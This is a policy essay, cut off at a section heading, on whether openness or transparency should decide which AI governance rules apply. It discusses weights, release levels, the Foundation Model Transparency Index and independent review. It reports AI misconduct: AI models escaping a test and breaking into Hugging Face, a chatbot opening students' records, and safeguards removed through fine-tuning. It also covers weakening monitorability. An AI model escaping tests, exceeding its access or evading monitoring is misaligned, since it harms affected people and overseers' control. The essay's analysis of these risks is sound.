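# Openness or transparency as the main dividing line in AI governance

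## The question and how to judge a dividing line

AI governance is the body of laws, standards and company practices that steer how people build, release and use artificial intelligence. Rule-makers must decide early whom the rules bind. A spam filter hardly needs the same oversight as a system that can find unknown security flaws in a bank's software, and a five-person start-up cannot handle the paperwork of a large laboratory. One popular approach sorts AI models by openness, meaning whether anyone can download the model or its developer keeps it. A rival approach sorts them by the developer's conduct, meaning whether it tells outsiders what they need to know, lets independent people check its claims, and keeps its systems on secure computers.

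The choice divides people who want much the same things. *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, by the computer scientists Asawa and Gonzalez, describes one camp that fears bad actors having powerful models and another that fears a few companies alone controlling the technology. Asawa and Gonzalez consider both fears legitimate.

### Weights, and who holds them

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and its competitors, consists mostly of numbers called weights, or parameters. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on how regulators can measure models, describes a model as a large set of numeric values in a certain arrangement. Training exposes the model to a great deal of data and adjusts the weights step by step. Anyone with a copy of the weights, suitable software and enough hardware can run the model and change it.

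Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the company's *Kimi K3* (2026). The software developer Willison (2026) found that the published weights came to 1.56 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive, but Moonshot AI recommends running them on 64 or more accelerators (specialised AI chips). Most people who use K3 will therefore never download it and will instead rent it from a company that has. Willison counted seven providers on a single marketplace on the day the weights came out.

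K3 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download the weights, whether or not the developer also publishes its data and code. (There are several degrees of openness on either side of that point.) The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and offers the model only through an app or a programming interface, or not at all. The model runs on machines the developer controls, so the developer can filter requests, watch for misuse, cut off a customer, or fix a flaw for everybody at once. Measures like these, together with training that teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests, are the model's safeguards.

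How well safeguards work depends heavily on who holds the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that none of the methods closed developers rely on gives reliable assurance for an open-weight model. Someone with a private copy can leave out any filter and retrain the model until it stops refusing. The developer also cannot take the model back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, notes that hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but that motivated people can still find copies stored or reposted elsewhere.

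The same freedom is the main attraction of open-weight models. People can adapt them to a minority language, study them for flaws, or run them on their own machines without sending private data to anyone.

### What a dividing line does

A dividing line is the attribute that decides which rules apply to a system or a developer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses the US limit on lead in toys and other products for children 12 and under to illustrate a line based on a property of the product itself. The attribute is lead content, and the threshold is 100 parts per million in any part a child can reach. The law relies on laboratory tests to detect the lead.

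Few dividing lines in AI policy are so direct. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The count is a proxy for what the model can probably do. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that lawmakers often use such proxies and that this is not an objection in itself. A proxy should be judged by how well it tracks what it stands in for.

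The first candidate for the main dividing line in AI governance is between open and closed models. This line does not settle which side should carry the heavier duties. One government might require extra tests before a developer publishes weights, while another might exempt open-weight developers from reporting. *Open vs. closed* (Gold, 2026) reported that the White House settled in August 2026 on a voluntary review of advanced models before release, and that people familiar with it told CNN it covered only the most powerful closed ones.

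The second candidate combines three things:

- transparency: disclosure, to the public or to a named authority, of how a developer built, tested, released and used a system;
- independent review: examination of the system, or of the developer's safety claims, by people the developer does not control;
- secure infrastructure: the computers, access rules and isolation that protect weights from theft and keep a running system within set limits.

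This approach divides developers by whether they meet the three conditions, whether or not they publish the weights. Calls for parts of this package come from inside and outside the industry. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments for common transparency rules, support for independent assessments, and requirements that developers, hosting companies and users secure the systems they control. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* treats the laboratories' voluntary promises as a start and argues for enforceable standards with independent oversight. The two candidate dividing lines are not fully separate, because a developer who publishes the weights has no theft left to prevent and cannot isolate copies that run on other people's machines.

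The question became pressing in July 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that on 16 July Moonshot unveiled K3, a model that would soon be free to download and that, by the company's own account, trailed only the two strongest closed models of the time. On the same day Hugging Face, the site where developers share models, disclosed a break-in by an AI agent. Five days later, by Willison's chronology, OpenAI acknowledged that its own closed models had escaped a test and carried out the attack. Both sides of the debate over open models found support in these events. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, describes safety advocates who expected worse attacks once open models caught up, and an industry coalition that stressed that Hugging Face had needed a Chinese open-weight model to investigate because a closed one refused to help. Washington was reportedly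 considering a ban on leading Chinese models, but their use kept growing. In August, seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla count cited in Hall's *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*.

### Five tests for a good line

Most research on what makes a good regulatory measure comes from debates about training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* lists six useful features of a measure, including that it tracks risk, resists circumvention and can be verified by outsiders. LawAI, a legal research institute, wants a clear, measurable and verifiable threshold that correlates with the risk or benefit at stake. The five tests below draw on this work but give more weight to what a developer can do and to what happens inside a company before release.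 They apply to every dividing line discussed below, including capability and country of origin.

1. The line tracks the danger. If it does not, the rules burden harmless systems and miss harmful ones. California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could outperform many of the most capable models of the day in coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that it would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill. The error also runs the other way, because as computing gets cheaper a fixed number takes in more and more unremarkable models.

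2. A regulator can observe the attribute before harm occurs. Developers can estimate training compute before they start, but they learn what a model can do only once it exists, and how many people use it only after release. Bommasani and colleagues call this "determination time", and it limits what a law can demand: rules on training data come too late for a developer who discovers after release that they applied. Outsiders also need some way to check. An earlier AI rule in New York left companies to decide for themselves whether it covered them, and widespread "null compliance" followed. Openness does oddly on this test. Anyone can see that weights are on the internet, but by then nobody can retrieve them. Moonshot announced K3's weights eleven days ahead; another developer could upload a model without a word.

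3. The line is hard to evade. A developer who cuts training compute usually gets a weaker model, so that dodge has a price. Doing badly on a benchmark on purpose may cost nothing. Even compute leaves room for creative accounting, since somebody has to decide whether failed training runs count, or the computing that went into making artificial training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn of a subtler kind of evasion. If a law applies only to models with known dangerous properties, developers have a reason not to look for them.

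4. It leads to a duty the developer can fulfil. A duty that nobody can meet is either a ban under another name or a dead letter. An order to recall a dangerous model makes sense for a closed model, whose developer can switch it off. It makes none for weights that strangers have already copied. A developer can, however, test a model before publishing it, and can include versions whose safeguards the testers have deliberately removed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model requires this kind of analysis, while conceding that nobody yet knows how to do it rigorously. Cost matters here too, since a duty within reach of a giant company may be out of reach for a university group.

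5. It covers the period before release as well as after. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare medicines with banking. A drug that has left the factory will not normally become riskier because of something the manufacturer does next, whereas a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. They put leading AI developers with the banks, and the events of July support them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to a research model that the company used only internally, and says that the models were running with reduced safeguards. This may not be unusual: Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports the view of the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that companies have often not put internal safeguards in place. Yet according to AEI, a Washington think tank, the break-in would not have triggered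 a report under the frontier AI laws of California, Illinois or New York.

That last test is a particular problem for openness, because every model is closed until the day of release, even if its developer plans to publish it. A rule for open-weight models needs another trigger, such as an announced intention to publish, if it is to apply in the months before release, when the developer could still change course.

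The lead limit does well on all five tests. The attribute is itself the poison, a laboratory can measure it before the toy reaches a shop, and the manufacturer can use a different paint. In AI, the tests conflict. The attributes closest to the danger, such as what a model can do in a cyberattack, can be measured only late and are hard to measure well, while training compute is known early but is a weaker indicator of danger. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that compute, if lawmakers use it at all, may work best as an easy-to-apply first filter for cases that need closer review. A line that fails one test can therefore still be useful for part of the job.

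### A real difference and the main difference

Much of the debate over open models treats two questions as one. The first is whether a dividing line describes a real difference between systems. The second is whether that difference should be the main one, meaning the first thing a regulator looks at when deciding which rules apply.

One can accept that openness affects a model's risks and still reject it as the main dividing line in AI governance. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* grants that an open model is easier to misuse or modify than an equivalent closed one, and that its developer may be unable to withdraw it, but still opposes holding open models back. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also accepts that nobody can recall released weights, but rejects the open/closed framing and proposes tiers of release that depend on demonstrated safety. Dario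 Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes closed models, wants government tests for every model above a certain level of capability, open or closed. Perrigo quotes him as saying that whether open models pose an increased risk "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance".

People also confuse the two questions in the other direction. The July break-in proved that closed models can do damage outside the company that built them, but it did not prove that openness makes no difference. Anyone who cites it as proof of that is answering the second question with evidence that bears only weakly on the first.

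A law can have a main dividing line and still use others. The EU's AI Act starts from training compute but lets the regulator consider other factors, including test results and the number of users. A law could likewise sort models by capability or by the developer's conduct, then add a tampering test for any model whose weights will become public. Such a law would account for openness without making it the main line. For openness to be the main line, a regulator would have to learn more about a model's danger from its openness than from the rival attributes, and learn it early enough to act.

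## What openness means in AI

The word "open" came to AI from software. A conventional program is open source if its developers publish the source code, the text that programmers write, under a licence that lets anyone use and alter it. Someone with the code has nearly everything needed to understand and rebuild the program. An AI model has no single counterpart to source code. Its behaviour comes mostly from weights that nobody wrote by hand, and a developer can publish or withhold each of the several other ingredients used to make them.

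### The parts of a model

The architecture is the plan of the network, which sets how an input passes through it to become an output. It contains nothing learned in training. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) compares the architecture to a blueprint and the weights to the furniture that determines how people use the building. Someone who has both the architecture and the weights can run the model, examine its inner workings and fine-tune it. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples to change its behaviour. It needs far less data and computing than the original training, and it does not require the original data.

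The training code consists of the programs that filtered the data and trained the model. Another team can use this code to check how the developer made the model and, given data and enough chips, repeat the process.

Access to training data helps people find out where a model's behaviour comes from and whether the developer should have used the material. Nobel and colleagues mention an investigation that found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in a widely used open dataset. The investigators could examine the dataset because it was public.

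Documentation covers a developer's reports on how it built and tested a model. Reading them takes no special hardware, and the developer of a closed model can publish them as easily as the developer of an open one.

The licence states what people may legally do with what the developer has published. Permissive licences require little more than credit. Copyleft licences require anyone who shares an altered version to use the same terms. Many AI developers write their own licences, with their own restrictions.

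### The Open Source Initiative's definition

The Open Source Initiative, which approves licences for open-source software, published its first definition of open-source AI in October 2024. The definition rests on four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. Nobody can exercise these freedoms without the right materials, so a developer must supply:

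- the weights;
- the complete code for training and running the system, including the code that filtered the data;
- "data information", meaning enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, developers must share any data they are free to reshare. If data is public or for sale, they must explain where to get it. If they cannot share data, they must describe it in enough detail that, in the case of medical records, a hospital could assemble a matching dataset from its own patients.

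That last allowance is still in dispute. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) records that some people think data serves as the source code, since the weights encode its statistical patterns, while others point to privacy, consent and licensing. The Open Source Initiative replies that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche, and that its volunteers found the code more important than the data for modifying a system. This is a fair answer for modification but a weaker one for auditing, because an outsider who receives only a description of the data has to trust it.

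The volunteers also tried the definition on existing models. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because components were missing, the legal terms were incompatible, or both.

In September 2026, as scores of businesses spoke up for open weights, the Open Source Initiative restated its position in *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better*. The article grants that open weights free people from dependence on one provider. But people who have only the weights cannot fully explain why a model gave a particular answer, so they can study and modify it only up to a point. The article's example of an open source model is Olmo, from the research institute Ai2. Researchers inserted new information into Olmo's training data and used saved copies from different stages of training to watch the model memorise and forget it, which they could not have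 done with the final weights alone.

Hardly any prominent model meets this standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases in August and found that none came with the data recipe the definition asks for. Mozilla's technology chief points to a Swiss public consortium as evidence that the standard can be met, since it released its model's weights, data and training code. A model's licence is not a reliable sign that it meets the standard. Half of the ten most-used models in an earlier edition of Mozilla's report carried a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative, but the Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) cautions that this does not mean they meet its definition. The European Open Source AI Index, which compares models component by component, says that little about Meta's Llama is open except the weights, which it calls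 "the most inscrutable component".

A law that used this definition as its dividing line would therefore put all sixteen of Mozilla's releases in the same category as ChatGPT. That may suit a programme of research grants, but it would be nearly useless for deciding what to do about powerful models that anyone can download. The definition also deliberately leaves out safety, because the Initiative regards responsible development as a separate topic.

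### Degrees of release

Another approach looks at how far outsiders can get into a system. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted five years of releases into six levels:

1. Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use the system, and outsiders may not even know it exists. DeepMind announced its language model Gopher but kept it to itself.
2. Staged: the developer releases the system in steps. OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting in 2019, while it studied possible harms.
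3. Hosted: people use the system through an app or website, as with the image generator Midjourney.
4. Programming interface: other software can send requests to the model, and the developer may allow fine-tuning. GPT-3 began this way.
5. Downloadable: outsiders get the weights but not every other component, such as the training data.
6. Fully open: outsiders get everything, as with GPT-J and BLOOM.

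Staged release is a timetable, while the scale's other five levels describe what access outsiders have at a given moment. Solaiman notes that GPT-2 had become downloadable by the time of writing. The steps between levels are unequal, because the developer's control over users drops sharply between the fourth level and the fifth.

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates what a developer makes available from what people can use. It breaks access down into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (software, interfaces and skill) and utility (such as which languages the model handles well). The gap between availability and access can be wide. The paper estimates that running the largest Llama 3.1 model at reduced precision took at least eight specialised chips, or about $200,000 before the cost of servers, and that DeepSeek v3 needed chips worth about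 $256,000.

They also compared those two open-weight models with two closed ones, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. People could use all four through a chat interface or a programming interface, and could fine-tune them. The main difference was that outsiders could host the open-weight models themselves. A malicious user with little technical skill may well find a polished chatbot more useful than a file of model weights.

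This weakens openness as a measure of danger, though perhaps less than it seems. Cost and skill depend on the user and the market, and they change, while the weights stay published. Solaiman and colleagues note that small models trained using DeepSeek's larger ones can run on a personal computer. As of September 2026, in Mozilla's comparison, the best model that runs on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below the overall leader on one widely used index. That is a large gap, but many people can obtain the hardware.

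### Is the binary false?

Nobel and colleagues, an electrical engineer and two law professors, argue that the debate rests on the flawed premise that a system is either open or closed. They say policymakers took this idea from software, where one component, the source code, did settle most questions. AI has at least eight components: computing hardware (and the electricity to run it), data, source code, weights, system prompts, operational controls and records (including usage logs), applications, and human labour. System prompts are standing instructions that the model receives with each user's request. Different companies control different components, and each component can be more or less open.

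Nobel and colleagues worry that treating openness as all-or-nothing makes an outright ban on open models look like a natural option. They propose "differential openness" instead. A policymaker would ask which components are open, how open they are, and what purpose the openness serves, and then pick a legal tool to match. For example, a government buying AI could require open documentation and compatible interfaces while the model itself stays proprietary. Limits on chip exports would affect who can run published weights but would not restrict the weights themselves. Nobel and colleagues present this more as a research agenda than a finished set of rules.

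The point about components is right, and it matters a good deal for research and competition policy. But their own survey of ten leading models makes the binary look less false than the argument suggests. Six of the models had public weights and four did not:

| Component | Six models with public weights | Four closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Code for running the model | Public for all six | Private for all four |
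| Training code | Private for five, public for Nvidia's Nemotron-4 | Private for all four |
| Training data | Private for five, partly open for Nemotron-4 | Private for all four |
| Type of training hardware | Disclosed for four | Disclosed for one |
| Logs and performance records | Private for all six | Private for all four |

In every case, the weights and the code for running them were either both public or both private. Nearly everybody kept training data and logs private. A developer could in principle choose among hundreds of combinations, but these ten fell roughly into two types. The survey is small and leaves out system prompts, which don't fit this pattern. Anthropic and xAI publish the prompts for their closed models, while OpenAI and Google do not.

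Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) focus on economic power in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, published in *Nature*. They argue that claims about open AI are often imprecise and tend to overlook how few companies dominate large-scale AI. An earlier version, *Open (For Business)* by Widder, West and Whittaker (2023), found that "open" was often closer to aspiration or marketing than to technical description.

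A model can be free to download and still leave most people dependent on large companies, partly because a handful of firms design and make the necessary chips. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position: If open source is to win, it must go public*, call weights "inert" until somebody pays for the computing, engineering and tools that turn them into a service. Releasing a model can also strengthen the company that releases it. Nobel and colleagues describe Meta's release of Llama as a way to get outside developers building on its technology while undercutting rivals who charge for access.

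In *When Openness Fails*, Paris and Rismani (2025) start from a distinction by Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) between the properties of a release (such as its licence), the actions it allows (such as modifying the model), and the effects people hope for (such as autonomy). Each can be present without the next. To explain why, Paris and Rismani draw on system safety, a branch of engineering that looks for the causes of accidents in how parts, people and institutions interact, because a system can fail even when every part works as designed.

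The paper illustrates the idea with an invented case in which an organisation publishes the weights, code and data of a language model for a minority dialect, hoping that its speakers will adapt it. The speakers may lack the money for computing, or may not know that "open source" means they can change the model. The organisation may not own the dataset, and later versions of the dataset may not be open. A local institution may get the model working and then be unable to maintain it. The paper measures nothing, so it cannot show how common such failures are, but it explains why a checklist of published files is a poor guide to who benefits.

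These criticisms mostly concern the benefits of openness and apply only partly to its risks. A benefit such as autonomy for dialect speakers requires many ordinary people to be able to use the model, whereas serious misuse may require only one capable group with rented chips.

### Four hard cases

DeepSeek published the weights and training methods of its R1 model but not the training data. R1 therefore falls short of the Open Source Initiative's definition, while another grading scheme, the Model Openness Framework, placed it in its "Open Model" class, as Smith and colleagues report. The missing data seriously hinders researchers who want to trace a bias to its source. But R1 counts as an open model for questions of misuse, because someone can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests without that data.

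Meta requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to obtain a separate licence for Llama, and its policy forbids a list of uses. Tan and colleagues add that Meta's licence is explicitly revocable. Such terms can keep a large competitor from using Llama, so the model is only partly open where competition is concerned. But a criminal who already has a copy of the model can ignore the terms, and revoking the licence doesn't remove existing copies.

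Fine-tuning through a closed interface is harder to classify, because it gives customers a power that people usually associate with open models. Solaiman and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning overrode the safeguards of closed models, sometimes when the customer had no bad intent. Still, the developer runs the fine-tuned version on its own machines, so it can inspect the training examples, test the result, and shut the customer out. A model can be closed even if its developer does none of these things.

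When a developer releases a model's weights a year after launch, the model's label changes from closed to open, but the model itself stays the same. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months, and Mozilla's ranking of leading models now has a category for "weights promised, not shipped". The developer's control over the model drops on the day the weights are released, but the danger doesn't necessarily rise as sharply. Mozilla cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trail closed ones by about four months on average. If that lag holds, other open models will already have overtaken a leading model by the time its weights are released a year after launch.

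One part of the distinction still applies in all four cases, namely whether people outside the developer's control have the weights. This is a factual question that does not depend on the developer's intentions or on what it calls the model. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before releasing the weights. Solaiman recounts that the weights leaked after 12 days, so outsiders had them regardless of the release plan. Downloads restricted to approved researchers are also less secure than they sound, because a recipient can pass the file to someone else.

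The test of who holds the weights also applies to individual copies of a model. Someone who downloads Kimi K3 holds its weights, but someone who rents it from a hosting company does not, and the company can filter and log requests much as a closed developer would. Knowing who holds the weights lets a regulator judge how far the developer's safeguards reach, but not what the model can do, what went into it, or how carefully anyone tested it.

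## What transparency means in AI

Transparency in AI can mean disclosure by the developer. Regulators need this for information they cannot learn from the model's weights, such as which tests the developer ran and what went wrong during development. The word can also mean that people can follow what a model is doing while it works. A system can be transparent in either sense without the other. For example, a company can be frank about a system that nobody understands.

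### About what, to whom, and how anyone would check

Calling a developer transparent means little without saying what it discloses. It can publish information about its training data, the computing power it used, its test results, security incidents, and how customers use the model. Many developers disclose a lot about one of these and nothing about the rest. Disclosures about a model also don't necessarily cover the products that run on it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 prominent AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with limited human involvement. Nearly all of them relied on three families of models (GPT, Claude and Gemini). Yet 135 of the index's 240 safety entries had no public information, and only four agents came with a safety evaluation of the agent itself.

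It also matters who receives the information, because rivals and attackers can use a public disclosure as well as customers, journalists and researchers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) quotes Google's reason for not publishing how much computing its training took, which is that the number, combined with other details, could expose trade secrets and help bad actors work out its methods. This argument is reasonable against public disclosure but much weaker against disclosure to a regulator. Bommasani and colleagues accept that a government agency or a certified auditor is sometimes the right audience.

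Audiences also differ in how well current transparency practices meet their needs. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 ordinary users of generative AI, 94 people who build with it and 56 policymakers. All three groups mainly wanted transparency to ensure accuracy and privacy. But only 28% of the users said current practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of the builders and 49% of the policymakers. The figure for policymakers is rough because the team found most of them through acquaintances.

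The California report treats transparency as a means to accountability, but often an insufficient one without separate verification, because statements from the party that holds the evidence are of little use if nobody else can test them. Bommasani and colleagues draw this lesson from the oil industry, where ExxonMobil's own researchers modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain.

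A high benchmark score may reflect memory more than ability if the model's training data contained the test questions. Outsiders can judge the score only if they know how much the training data and the test overlap, and none of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues assessed disclosed this adequately. Independent reviewers can do some of the checking themselves if they get access.

### Whether anyone can read the system

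Many current models write out intermediate steps in ordinary language, called the chain of thought, before they answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) described this text as an unusual opportunity because people can search it for signs that a system is about to misbehave. They warned that such monitoring misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity may be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their design decisions affect it.

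The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses a broader notion. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. On 2 December 2026 the institute published findings from its pre-release tests of frontier models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make a model monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

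Disclosure rules are limited because a developer may report everything it knows about an incident and still be unable to explain why the system acted as it did. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) argues that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability.

Open weights make a model only partly transparent. Someone who runs a private copy can study the model's internal computations and see all the text it produces, whereas the developer of a closed model can hide the intermediate steps from customers. But if those steps are a poor guide to how the model reached its answer, access to the weights does not make them more reliable. A regulator therefore has to assess monitorability separately from openness, for both open and closed models.

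### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most complete measure of developers' transparency is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team based at Stanford started in October 2023. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that can serve as the base for many products. The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. In the 2025 edition, 34 of them cover how the model is made, including data, labour, computing, energy and cost. Another 30 cover the model's properties, abilities, risks, safeguards and release. The remaining 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model, whether the company reports misuse, and how it enforces its rules.

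Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies for reports on their flagship models, and seven sent one. The team picked six more companies for their importance and compiled reports on them from public documents, while an AI agent searched the same kinds of sources. Two researchers independently scored each of the 1,300 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 89.4% and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then object or supply more information, which raised scores by almost ten points on average.

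| Company and model | Weights | Who prepared the report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | Open | Company | 95 |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | Closed | Company | 72 |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | Open | Company | 66 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | Closed | Index team | 46 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Closed | Company | 41 |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | Closed | Company | 39 |
| OpenAI, o3 | Closed | Company | 35 |
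| DeepSeek, R1 | Open | Index team | 32 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Open | Company | 31 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | Open | Index team | 26 |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | Closed | Index team | 18 |
| Midjourney, V7 | Closed | Index team | 14 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | Closed | Index team | 14 |

The average score in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of the first edition. Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, on which they earned 15% of the available points. Only IBM described its data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it. No company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Companies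 have less incentive to publish risk results, because bad ones can be used in lawsuits against them, whereas good capability results help sell a model.

Wan and colleagues infer from the wide range of scores that transparency depends mostly on how much a company cares about it, because nothing in the market forces a company to disclose or stops it from doing so. IBM's score of 95 shows that a commercial developer can answer nearly every item. But IBM put the total cost of one Granite model at about $10 million, which is small by industry standards. A company at the frontier would probably give away more by answering the same questions. The developers whose models use the most computing, according to outside estimates, disclose the least about it.

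### How openness and transparency come apart

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) distinguishes openness from transparency, which people often treat as synonyms. By its definitions, a model is open if its weights are publicly available, and a company is transparent if it discloses significant information about its practices. The article advises caution in assuming that one leads to the other.

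Developers of open flagship models have a higher average transparency score than developers of closed ones, but only because of two companies. The five open developers average 50.0 points and the eight closed developers average 34.9. Among the open developers, IBM and AI21 Labs average 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba average 30, which is below the closed group. (Wan and colleagues give 82.5 and 25.3 in one passage, but those figures do not match the final scores.) The medians reverse the order, with 32 for the open developers and 37 for the closed ones. A regulator who expected openness to bring disclosure would have been wrong about DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, the most prominent open developers of 2025.

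Most of the open developers' lead comes from indicators on how they made their models. On the index's ten indicators covering risks and the safeguards built into the model, open developers averaged 3.6 points and closed developers 3.4, calculated from the published results. A safety regulator can therefore infer almost nothing about how much a developer has disclosed on risk from the fact that its weights are public.

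*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026), a newer audit, covers only models with public weights. It applied 24 of the index's indicators, all concerning pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, to 41 model releases. Scores ranged from 1 to 18. The 27 releases that offered little beyond the weights averaged 5.19, and the 14 that also came with substantial training code and data resources averaged 16.07. Part of this gap is due to the grouping, which used some of the same criteria as the scoring.

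In 24 comparisons between consecutive releases in the same model family, the transparency score fell eleven times and rose six times. DeepSeek's first three entries scored 6 and the next three scored 5, 4 and 3, although all six had public weights. Llama went from 10 to 6 and back up to 8. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17, but the newer release gained three disclosures and lost three others. A developer that documented its models well last year may not do so this year, so a rule based on transparency would have to apply to each release separately.

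### What the scores cannot show

The fall from 58 to 41 overstates the decline, because the index changed. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged. The team also made some of the old ones stricter. A company could once earn a point by broadly describing what its model did, such as generating text, but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Four companies entered for the first time, and all scored low. Without them, the 2025 average would have been 49.

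Still, some of the decline is real. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing supplier in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, and Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

A second difficulty is that companies can raise their scores by cooperating. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% to 30% in a year. Companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged 54 points, while those that left the reports to the index team averaged 25. That difference is nearly twice the gap between open and closed developers.

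Secretive companies may be less willing to take part. Wan and colleagues tested this with six indicators based on public material, such as a change log, that the team could have found without a company's help. The cooperating companies averaged 4.6 of the six points, and the others averaged 3.5. So the cooperating companies seem to be somewhat more transparent, though by less than the total scores suggest. With only 13 companies, one unusual firm can produce a trend. Among the companies that wrote their own reports, the open developers still lead by 64 to 47, but without IBM the lead shrinks to less than two points.

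The largest gap is between disclosure and safety. Every indicator counts the same, so disclosing how much water training used earns as much as disclosing an outside test for dangerous abilities. A worrying test result earns the same point as a reassuring one. Companies can earn some points without having the information, if they say so and name the supplier that has it. Four companies tested for risks before release and published the results. OpenAI was one of them and scored 35, while Writer came second overall without being one of the four.

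The index also scores only flagship models that companies have released, so even a perfect score would have given outsiders no information about the internal research model that OpenAI mainly blamed for the July break-in.

The scores are also ageing, as the Stanford team had published no 2026 edition by early December 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a separate publication with a similar name, reports the 2025 decline but is not a new round of scoring. Wan and colleagues expected European disclosure law to improve the next results on training data, but nobody can yet confirm this from the index.

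### A documented closed model and an undocumented open one

Writer, which sells AI to businesses, has not released the weights of its Palmyra X5 model. But it has told the public how much computing, energy and water the model took, how the company organises the people working on it, and what the model cost (around $7 million to $8 million). Writer does well on what it discloses and to whom, but outsiders mostly have to trust its claims, because they have no copy of the model to examine and Writer did not publish the code and prompts needed to repeat its capability tests.

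Alibaba's Qwen 3 is close to the reverse. The company disclosed the model's architecture and the size of its training data, but it earned no points on risks, safeguards built into the model, usage or monitoring after release. Anyone with enough hardware can still download Qwen 3, run safety tests, remove its refusals and test again without Alibaba's permission. But they cannot tell from the downloaded file whether Alibaba tested for the same dangers before release or has since learned of misuse.

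Dividing models by openness would group Qwen 3 with Granite, whose developer, IBM, answered 95 of the 100 items, and Writer's Palmyra X5 with Grok 3, whose developer answered 14. Dividing them by disclosure would separate both pairs, but it would favour Writer partly for publishing its water use. For safety, a regulator would need a shorter list, weighted towards tests, incidents and safeguards, and a way to verify the answers. Developers could provide those answers before release, whether or not they publish the weights.

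## Independent review of AI systems

A developer's disclosures are more useful if someone outside its control can check them. Outside reviewers also find things that nobody thought to disclose. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, the auditor August (2026) describes a university chatbot meant to answer general questions about the academic calendar that had started opening students' personal records. The university's engineers had seen this in the access logs and fixed it. No rule required them to record it, so they didn't, and outsiders know about it only because the university chose to hire an auditor.

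### Who chooses, who pays and who publishes

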